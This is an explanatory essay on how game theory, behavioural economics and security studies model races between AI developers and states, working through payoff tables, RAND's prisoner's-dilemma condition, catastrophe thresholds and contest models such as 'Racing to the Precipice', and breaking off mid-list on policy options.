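# What behavioural economics, game theory and security studies say about races between AI developers

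## Races between AI developers and the disciplines that study them

An AI race is a competition between companies or states in which being first to some level of AI capability brings a large advantage. The companies are those developing the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the states, in most writing on the subject, are the United States and China. The worry is that competitors who would all prefer to go slowly may each hurry, and skimp on safety work, because they expect the others to hurry. Game theorists, economists and scholars of international security have studied similar competitions since the early Cold War, including naval and missile races and rivalry between firms, and researchers much later applied their methods to AI.

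### What the racers are after

The prize in an AI race is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain why a state might care so much about getting there first. AI systems already do some of the engineering work on new AI systems. If each generation speeds up work on the next, capability could grow very fast (an "intelligence explosion"), and a country slightly ahead at the start could end up far ahead. Some analysts fear that such a country could neutralise an adversary's nuclear deterrent by locating the adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that stops every missile.

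For a company, the advantage is profit. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a game-theoretic model of two AI firms, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

Analysts disagree about how large the advantage would be and how long it would last. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Others expect espionage to eliminate any lead, and sceptics of very fast change point out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

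It is also unclear whether the United States and China are both racing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. But Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Unfortunately, a government that believes its rival is racing has much the same reasons to hurry whether or not it is right.

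### Speed, safety and who bears the harm

Most arguments about AI races depend on the speed-safety trade-off, the assumption that effort or time spent on safety slows a developer relative to its rivals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the usual account of where this leads. One company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, which puts pressure on its competitors to cut theirs. In the end, every company does less safety work than it would like, and their relative positions are about the same as before.

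*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI might cause a civilisational disaster, points out that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination between developers and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the result. For example, a bank that will only buy a dependable model gives its supplier a commercial reason to test. Competition probably does the most harm to precautions whose value no customer notices, which include most precautions against a rare disaster.

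"Catastrophe" here means the severe outcome that unsafe development risks, and researchers differ over who suffers it. In the game that language models play in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company that takes too many risks can lose all its winnings, while its competitor keeps everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever was ahead. Rendall and colleagues are concerned with people losing control of superintelligence, which would harm all of humanity, including the great majority who never entered the race.

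Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose a shortcut is worth 10 to a company and carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the company 500 and everyone else 100,000. The company's expected loss is 5, which is less than the 10 it gains, so the shortcut is profitable. The expected loss to everyone else is 1,000. A company that considers only its own gains and losses will take the shortcut even if it has no rivals. Racing makes this problem worse by raising the value of shortcuts, but ending the race would not remove it. Fudenberg and Koh leave these wider losses out of their firms' payoffs, and note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they gave these losses any weight.

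### Players, payoffs and four games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The payoff is a number representing how much the player values the outcome, and it can reflect anything the player cares about, such as money, safety, prestige or survival.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. It introduces the subject with an example of two friends choosing between two coffee shops. Each prefers a different shop, but both would rather be together than at their favourite alone. Meeting at either shop is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Neither friend has a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the others do, because each friend's best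 choice depends on where the other goes.

The simplest AI race has two developers, each of which either holds back or races. Holding back may mean pausing, or doing the full safety work before moving on. Game theorists call holding back "cooperating" and racing "defecting". Each developer has four possible payoffs, labelled here with the standard letters from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. R, the reward, is the payoff when both cooperate, and P, the punishment, is the payoff when both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets S, the sucker's payoff, and the other gets T, the temptation. Which game the developers are in depends on how they rank these four payoffs. The numbers below are invented to fit two of the rankings.

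| Outcome for one developer | Payoff | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | R | 3 | 4 |
| It holds back, the rival races | S | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival holds back | T | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | P | 1 | 1 |

In a **prisoner's dilemma** the ranking is T > R > P > S. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was interested in game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers to free each one for testifying against a partner who stays silent. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. In the table, a developer whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. A developer whose rival races gets 1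 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if both held back.

The **stag hunt**, or assurance game, has the ranking R > T > P > S. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, retells Rousseau's story of hunters who surround a stag. If all keep their places, they eat well. If one runs after a passing rabbit, the stag escapes, the deserter eats lightly and the rest go hungry. Only two numbers in the table have changed places, but a developer whose rival holds back now does best to hold back as well (4 against 3). If the rival races, racing is still the better choice. There are two Nash equilibria, both holding back and both racing, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. With these numbers, a developer should hold back if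 it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. If being left behind were worse, with S at −3 instead of 0, it would need to be more than 80% sure.

**Chicken** has the ranking T > R > S > P. Two drivers speed towards each other, and a driver who swerves alone is humiliated, but that is better than a collision. Each therefore wants to keep going only if the other swerves. An AI race would look like this if both sides thought that racing together would almost certainly end in a catastrophe for both, since even holding back and coming second would then be better than both racing.

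In **deadlock**, at least one player prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation (P > R). A government that felt sure of winning and thought catastrophe unlikely might rank the outcomes this way, and an agreement would then offer no joint gain. Oye repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that analysts who see conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties missed a mutual benefit. The opposite case is harmony, in which a player would rather cooperate alone than defect alone. Developers would be in harmony if safety work reliably won customers. Researchers disagree about which game describes the AI race. The answer matters for policy because reassurance can be enough in a stag hunt, but does little in a one-off prisoner's dilemma and is irrelevant in deadlock.

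In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) worked out what would make cooperation more likely in the stag hunt and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The options are to raise the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) or for cooperating while the other side defects (S), to lower the payoff for defecting while the other side cooperates (T) or for mutual defection (P), or to give each side better grounds for expecting the other to cooperate. Repetition helps because it allows conditional cooperation, which means cooperating as long as others do, or are expected to. Conditional cooperation requires some form of verification, meaning outside checks that a party is keeping an agreement, because a developer cannot respond to a defection it never finds out about.

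### Promises, threats and suspicion

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others believe because whoever made it would suffer for breaking it or cannot break it. The classic treatment is *The Strategy of Conflict*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), first published in 1960. In one of its examples, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller won't believe him if he just says he will pay no more than $16,000, because the seller knows the house is worth more to him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller, who can see this, must accept $16,000 or lose the sale, and the buyer has gained by giving up freedom of choice. Schelling adds that the seller might get around this by paying the third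 person to cancel the bet. The political scientist Dan Reiter describes how Schelling's idea of "tying hands" helped to explain how the United States could credibly threaten war in defence of interests around the world. The same reasoning applies when an AI company announces that it will stop development at some level of danger. Its rivals have little reason to count on the announcement if nothing happens to the company when it continues anyway.

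A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure and lead them to respond, even if nobody wants a fight. In Jervis's best-known example, Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size inevitably threatened any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, the British saw it as an offensive weapon aimed at them, and often overlooked that German colonies and trade had been at the mercy of the British navy all along. Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded in favour of building without mentioning the possibility that neither would. Rendall and colleagues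 observe that AI adds a further difficulty, because nobody can count AI capability as they would planes or missiles, so two governments may form quite different ideas of who is ahead.

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs its benefit. For Schelling, it works through the other side's expectations and makes sense only between parties with some common interest, even if that is only avoiding mutual disaster. Some threats are credible because the threatener would carry them out anyway, as when a firm warns that it will match a competitor's price cut. A threat that would also hurt the threatener, such as massive retaliation for a small encroachment, needs a commitment to make it credible, because once the encroachment has happened there is no longer any reason to retaliate. In a university lecture, Slantchev (2014) distinguishes deterrence from compellence, which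 aims to make an opponent do something, and argues that, contrary to common belief, a credible threat doesn't have to hurt its target more than the party carrying it out.

### What each discipline asks

Game theorists ask what rational players would do, given their payoffs and what they know. Schelling recommended using the answers as a benchmark from which to approximate reality more closely, since real decision-makers depart from rationality in many different ways. Some miscalculate, some never receive messages meant for them, and some are groups whose members want different things, as all AI companies and governments are to some extent. Behavioural economists study what people do. They have participants play a game, often for money, and compare their choices with those a rational player would make. Security scholars study what armed states have done and what others could make them do.

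Security scholars start from "anarchy", which Oye and Jervis use to mean that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements. This condition holds only partly for companies, because two AI companies in the same country do have such an authority above them. A legislature can fine a company that skips safety tests, which lowers T directly, while the United States and China would have to arrange any such penalty between themselves.

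These disciplines offer six kinds of evidence. Formal models establish what follows from a set of assumptions, so their conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. Deterrence theory helps distinguish believable threats from empty ones, but strategists developed it largely around nuclear weapons, which are easier to count than AI capability. Experiments record real human choices, but the participants do not run AI companies or governments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for example, participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. In simulated races, human experts or language models play the developers, but neither has a real company or country at stake. The historical record contains decisions that governments made in real danger, but the cases are few and none involved a technology that might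 itself escape human control. The conduct of today's AI companies and governments, including their recent pledges and pauses, is the only direct evidence about the actual racers, but outsiders see only part of it and cannot observe what would have happened without the competition.

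## Two-player games and the choice to race or hold back

### The argument for racing

People who want their own side to race often agree that superintelligence would be dangerous, but they argue that somebody will build it anyway and that a more reckless or more tyrannical builder would make things worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a widely cited version of this argument in 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. He expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had perhaps 20 to 30 years' lead in technology, beat the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 soldiers. He thinks China could catch up by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States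 and by stealing algorithms from poorly secured American labs. He argues that a dictator with superintelligence might then rule permanently, because an army and police force of obedient machines would never stage a coup.

Aschenbrenner's case also rests partly on safety. He accepts that people might fail to control superintelligence, and says that the leading country may have to delay by perhaps six months at a critical moment to get this right. It could do that and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months. He considers a safety treaty with China fanciful, because either side could break out of it quickly, and each would be tempted to and would fear that the other would. He wants the United States to build a healthy lead and then use it to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

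Rendall and colleagues point out that this plan works only if several things go right. The United States must reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. It must then intimidate the Chinese government into accepting American rules, or disarm and overthrow it without unacceptable losses. And it must still care about safety once it is ahead. Officials in Beijing could make the same argument for a Chinese lead. If both governments act on it, neither gets a healthy lead, and both end up in the close race that Aschenbrenner thinks most dangerous.

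Still, a bad plan may be better than no plan. If two rivals who fully understood the danger would race anyway, the argument for racing is hard to rebut. Whether they would race depends on their payoffs.

### RAND's condition for a prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate and do less work on reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI first. The winner receives A, and the other country receives B, the benefit of using the technology later. If both move at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. A country that stays at the baseline pace while its rival accelerates wins with a lower probability, x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands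 for shared dangers such as uncontrolled AGI, new weapons of mass destruction or a great-power war.

Suppose the rival stays at the baseline pace. Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. If the rival accelerates, both countries will pay c whatever happens, so accelerating brings the same gain for free. It is therefore always the best reply to a rival who accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

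(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt (the report calls it a coordination game) if c is the larger of the two.

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.2, so the gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 80 = 24. If c is 10, a country gets 60 when both hold back, 74 when it accelerates alone and 50 when both accelerate. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, a country gets only 54 by accelerating alone, so it should stay at the baseline pace if it trusts its rival. The report's model can produce either game, but its title names only one.

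Abraham and colleagues also model a game of many rounds, in which AGI has some chance of arriving in each round and ordinary AI progress brings smaller returns until it does. Two countries can then hold back even when c is low, provided that steady development brings higher returns in the meantime than accelerating alone. With c at 10, accelerating alone has a net advantage of 14 when AGI arrives. To offset this, steady development must return about 1.6 more per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 14 more if the chance is 50%. Restraint that rests on ordinary commercial returns therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

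The report recommends that the United States and China develop a common assessment of the risks, share information and find ways to verify what the other is doing. According to the formula, it should also help to narrow the gap between A and B, for instance by promising the loser a share of the benefits. These conclusions depend on strong assumptions, most of which Abraham and colleagues list themselves. The model assumes that both countries know and agree on every number, and that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger created by the first.

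### How likely must catastrophe be?

In RAND's model, c combines how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. Separating the two shows how worried the players must be before restraint becomes possible.

Suppose that a country which builds superintelligence has a probability p of losing control of it. Losing control is a catastrophe for everyone, and each player values it at D, a negative number. If the builder keeps control, it gets W and its rival gets −W. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first superintelligence matters. If neither builds it, both get 0. The four payoffs are then:

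- Both hold back: R = 0
- It races alone: T = (1 − p)W + pD
- It holds back alone: S = −(1 − p)W + pD
- Both race: P = pD, because the equal chances of winning and losing cancel out

Both racing is always worse than both holding back, since pD is negative. Holding back alone is worse still. The only comparison left open is between T and R. Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint if (1 − p)W is less than p|D|, where |D| is the size of D without its minus sign. Rearranging gives the threshold:

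p > W / (W + |D|)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. If W is 1 and D is −9, so that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

| Outcome for one country | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (R) | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone (T) | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both race (P) | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It holds back alone (S) | −1.40 | −2.60 |
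| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

At 5%, a country that is sure its rival will hold back still gains 0.50 by racing. At 20%, the prize for racing unopposed has an expected value of −1, so the country does better to hold back too. But if the rival races, racing is still the better reply in both columns.

The threshold is very sensitive to D. If catastrophe is only as bad as losing the race, the threshold is 50%, and if catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The value of losing doesn't appear in the formula, because a country that breaks a mutual pause would be racing alone and so runs no risk of losing. This matters for Aschenbrenner's argument, because it means that the prospect of living under a victorious dictatorship, however horrible, cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

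What that horror does is raise the amount of trust a country needs. In a stag hunt, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than

(P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

At p = 20% this comes to 0.8/1.8, or 44%. If losing were as bad as catastrophe (−9 instead of −1), the required trust would be 80%. It rises steeply as p falls towards the threshold. At p = 12%, a country with the original payoffs would need to be 81% sure that its rival would hold back, even though the game is already a stag hunt.

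### Changing the assumptions

The next table keeps W = 1, D = −9 and p = 20%, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | How sure of its rival a country must be before it holds back |
|---|---|
| As above | 44% |
| Losing is as bad as catastrophe | 80% |
| The country would win 90% of the time if both raced | 59% |
| The country would win 10% of the time if both raced | 14% |
| The rival's AI is twice as likely to escape control (40%) | 62% |
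| The loser's AI is as dangerous as the winner's | Holding back is best whatever the rival does |

**Equal odds.** A country that is well ahead has more to give up by stopping. Above the threshold, it only needs more assurance. Below the threshold, the problem is bigger. At p = 5%, a country with a 90% chance of winning would expect 0.31 from an open race and 0 from mutual restraint, so it is in deadlock.

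**Only the winner's AI matters.** This assumption holds if the first superintelligence prevents any other. If the loser's system is also built and could escape control, two racers create more danger than one. With independent risks of 20% each, the chance of catastrophe is 36%, and a country does worse by joining the race (−3.24) than by staying out (−2.60). With these payoffs, holding back becomes the dominant strategy once p is above 11%. How bad a race looks therefore depends partly on the technical question of whether the first superintelligence could or would stop the second.

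**Leaders may not weigh catastrophe as the model does.** D is how bad a catastrophe seems to the decision-maker, and a president or chief executive might not put it at −9. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival, as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied. An official who thought catastrophe only twice as bad as winning is good would have a threshold of 33%. A company that ignores most of the harm to outsiders also has a smaller |D| than humanity as a whole, and so a higher threshold. W can be personal too, since an executive who hopes that superintelligence will cure the diseases of old age in time for him may value winning more than his shareholders do.

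### When the two sides disagree about the danger

The calculations so far use the same p for both countries. But AI researchers disagree widely about the risk, and there is no reason to expect two governments to agree.

Suppose that country A puts p, the chance of catastrophe, at 5% and country B puts it at 20%, with the payoffs otherwise as before. A is then in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever B does. B is in a stag hunt and would hold back if A did too, but if it knows A's view, it will expect A to race and will race as well. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. If B became more cautious, it would still race unless it came to prefer losing to racing. In this model that never happens while p is below 100%, because the danger is the same whether one country races or both do.

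This is a two-player case of the unilateralist's curse, a term Rendall and colleagues take from other writers. When any one actor can go ahead alone, the least cautious actor determines the outcome.

Suspicion alone can have the same effect. Suppose both countries privately put p at 20%, but each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other puts it at 5%. Each then sees at most a 40% chance that its rival will hold back, which is less than the 44% it needs to hold back itself, so both race even though neither believes that racing is worthwhile. They would stop if each could see what the other really thought, so the common risk assessment that Abraham and colleagues recommend could be more useful than two equally alarming assessments kept secret.

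### Would states choose restraint?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to defeat the argument for racing on its own terms. They grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes the race dangerous in three ways:

- A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. Secrecy offers no way out, because a project that leaks lets the rival keep pace, and a project that doesn't leak gives the rival more reason to attack.
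- A system able to overpower any army would be the worst possible thing to lose control of. It would also probably have emerged from very rapid progress, with little time to develop methods of control.
- The few people in charge of such a system could overpower their own country's institutions, including the liberal democracy that an American project was supposed to defend.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate, 2 for defecting alone, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. With those payoffs, a state need only be 11% sure that its rival will cooperate for cooperation to be the better choice, so they claim that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But they chose the payoffs to illustrate the point, and the table above shows that the required figure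 can easily rise to 60% or 80%. They also assume that states care most about survival and treat being at another state's mercy as a worst case, which raises the level of trust required.

They themselves give an example in which a state would race. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. If an agreement brought the 20% figure below 10%, the United States would hold back, with its values unchanged.

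The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a race in which a state that pauses can still win, which makes pausing less of a sacrifice. Pausing removes the state's risk of catastrophe but slows it down. A state that races accepts a 15% risk. This figure is based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave disasters of this kind at least a 10% chance. A safe win is worth 1, losing a winner-takes-all race safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs everyone C. The model also includes the gap in capability between the states, the size of the winner's advantage and uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

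For two equally capable states that are fairly certain what it takes, the formulas in the paper give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both race. The paper calls this "Preemption".
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, both pausing and both racing are equilibria ("Trust").
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races ("Safe Harmony").

Doubling the uncertainty, or cutting the winner's advantage by 30%, lowers the 1.6 to about 0.8. If one state has a 90% chance of winning at equal speed and C is between about 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races, a lopsided case called "Subversion".

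This reverses the earlier table, in which the leader was harder to persuade than the laggard. The difference comes from what a pause does. If it stops superintelligence altogether, the leader gives up a prize it would probably have won. If it only slows development, the leader can be careful and still expect to win, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake. Negotiators would therefore need to know which kind of pause they were discussing to tell which side would need the larger incentive.

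*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cites open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence is weaker than the mathematics, because letters and polls show what researchers and voters think, while the model depends on how the leaders of two governments weigh catastrophe against supremacy. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration still cites the danger of losing ground to competitors when it argues against regulation. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely.

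Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication. His first game is a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. He then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because Abraham and colleagues find that it can help. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes cumulative risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation, so in his analysis, too, cooperation depends on the players having something to fear besides each other.

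### Assurance and enforcement

In the prisoner's dilemma at p = 5%, trust does not help, because a country that was certain its rival would hold back would still gain 0.50 by racing. A penalty for racing of between 0.50 and 0.95 would turn the game into a stag hunt, and a larger penalty would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. The United States and China have no government above them to impose the penalty, so each would have to believe that the other would impose it.

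At p = 20%, cooperation needs no penalty, only enough confidence that the rival will cooperate too, here 44%. Katzke and Futerman therefore expect an agreement on superintelligence to need little enforcement. They suggest that a state could promise to cooperate if its rival does, and that inspections or satellite observation of data centres could provide this confidence, subject to the usual difficulties of verifying arms control.

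Promises alone would probably not be enough, even in a stag hunt. A country that secretly intends to race still prefers its rival to hold back (−1.00 compared with −1.80), so it too has a reason to promise restraint. The rival therefore learns little from the promise and needs evidence that a racing country would find hard to fake, such as idle data centres.

Enforcement may also be worth having as insurance, because p can change. Suppose two countries agree to pause because both put the risk at 20%, and safety researchers then reduce it to 5%. Even an all-out race is now less dangerous, but each country has a reason to break the agreement that it didn't have when it signed. A government also gains that reason if it merely persuades itself that the risk has fallen. An agreement that relies on assurance alone therefore works only while both sides remain sufficiently afraid. Penalties for racing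 would help in either game, so governments that are unsure which game they are in, or how long they will stay in it, have a reason to negotiate penalties while both still want the pause.

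## Contest models of how much safety competitors give up

The two-player games above give each side only two options, racing and holding back. Developers who race also have to decide how much safety work to do, such as how long to test a new model before releasing it. Economists study choices like this with contest models, in which competitors choose how much effort to make or risk to take, and these choices affect each one's chance of winning a prize.

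### Racing to the precipice

Many later papers on AI races start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, with every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety.

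A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a catastrophe.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and let Δ be the leader's advantage over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. The runner-up's AI would then work with a probability just under s − Δ, so this is also its payoff from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore stays behind as long as

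(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that keeps it in first place, which is s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

For example, let the leader's capability be 0.9, the runner-up's 0.7 and enmity 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the race has a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe. The runner-up gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by losing and could overtake only with a safety level below 0.2, so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the runner-up could overtake with just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by losing. The leader therefore gives up more than half of its safety to deter a runner-up that never builds anything.

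### What a lead buys

This formula supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument for building a healthy lead. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4, and a lead of 0.5 gives complete safety.

But the leader's safety depends on its lead divided by enmity. A government that doubles its lead is no safer if it also makes losing look twice as bad to its rival, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1, for example. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that capability comes from chance, so no team can spend money to get ahead or catch up. The model therefore gives the value of a lead to a team that already has one, but not what happens when two countries both try to get one.

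A lead also does less good if the laggard is willing to deploy its technology anyway. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they have learned to make it safer. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. If the two are bitter enemies and the laggard is capable, it may use the technology while still behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the most capable team always wins, because it cuts safety just enough to stay ahead.

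### When it helps to know a rival's capability

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The table shows the chance of catastrophe, calculated from the paper's formulas. A higher μ means that differences in capability matter more and a team gains less by cutting safety.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
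|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, every column shows the least risk when teams don't know who is ahead. In the first column, two such teams both choose complete safety. If they can see each other's capabilities, a leader with a narrow lead cuts its safety. Cases with a wide lead can't offset this, because a leader can't be more than completely safe.

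Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on e and μ. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if every team's capability is low, which is unlikely when μ is large. A team that knows everyone's capability takes risks when another team is close behind, which happens much more often. When e and μ are both small, however, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability, as in the last column.

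Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. With public information, they shrink the average lead, which is μ/(n + 1) for n teams, from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth with five. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. With e at 1 and μ at 10, the risk then falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because the best of five teams is very unlikely to be weak.

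*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) is more favourable to openness. In its model, how much a small lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning depends on how decisive the race is. States that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close drastically reduce safety to win. Overall, public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues' race is as decisive as possible, because the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Much of the disagreement about information therefore comes from this assumption about decisiveness.

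The effect of the information also depends on what a state would believe without it. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a state that overestimates its rival puts too much into capability, which raises the risk. Correcting that belief should make the race safer. And a state that learns it is far behind may give up the prize.

What AI companies know about each other falls somewhere between the private and public information cases, because they can test each other's released models but not the ones still in the laboratory. Fudenberg and Koh model this gap as a delay between developing a capability and deploying it. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes it harder for the two to keep to a slow pace. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to keep their knowledge secret when enmity or capability is high, although they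 recognise that secrecy could make it harder to build trust. But teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to a rival, and secrecy looks like bad advice if developers can respond.

### A budget for speed and safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, safety slows a team down, but the model does not include the team's resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety delays AGI but lowers the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm, not only the one that caused it. If the same total resources are divided among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed and less on safety, so AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

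Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though the firm that achieves AGI can now expect a net loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, building AGI has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. This value turns negative when the chance of catastrophe passes one third. If competition pushes the chance up to 40%, the expected value is −2, so a firm with no rivals would stop. But a firm whose rival builds AGI instead can expect −8, because it bears the same 40% risk without any chance of the prize. Each firm would therefore prefer that nobody build AGI, but would rather build it itself than have a rival do so.

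An article about the paper quotes Dziuda as saying that firms race "because other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). The same logic could explain why some executives both warn about AI and build it, and why a firm might welcome rules that bind everyone.

Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom once it arrives changes sign at the critical market size. With few competitors, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms have room to spend on safety as well as capability, while in a more crowded race they make it more dangerous. A tax or limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. Even there, however, richer firms leave everyone else less time to prepare, which this comparison of risk on arrival does not take into account.

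Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that three other policies can help in some circumstances:

- **Consolidation.** Fewer firms means less pressure to choose speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. Fudenberg and Koh report the opposing worry that government intervention would mainly protect incumbents and their profits.
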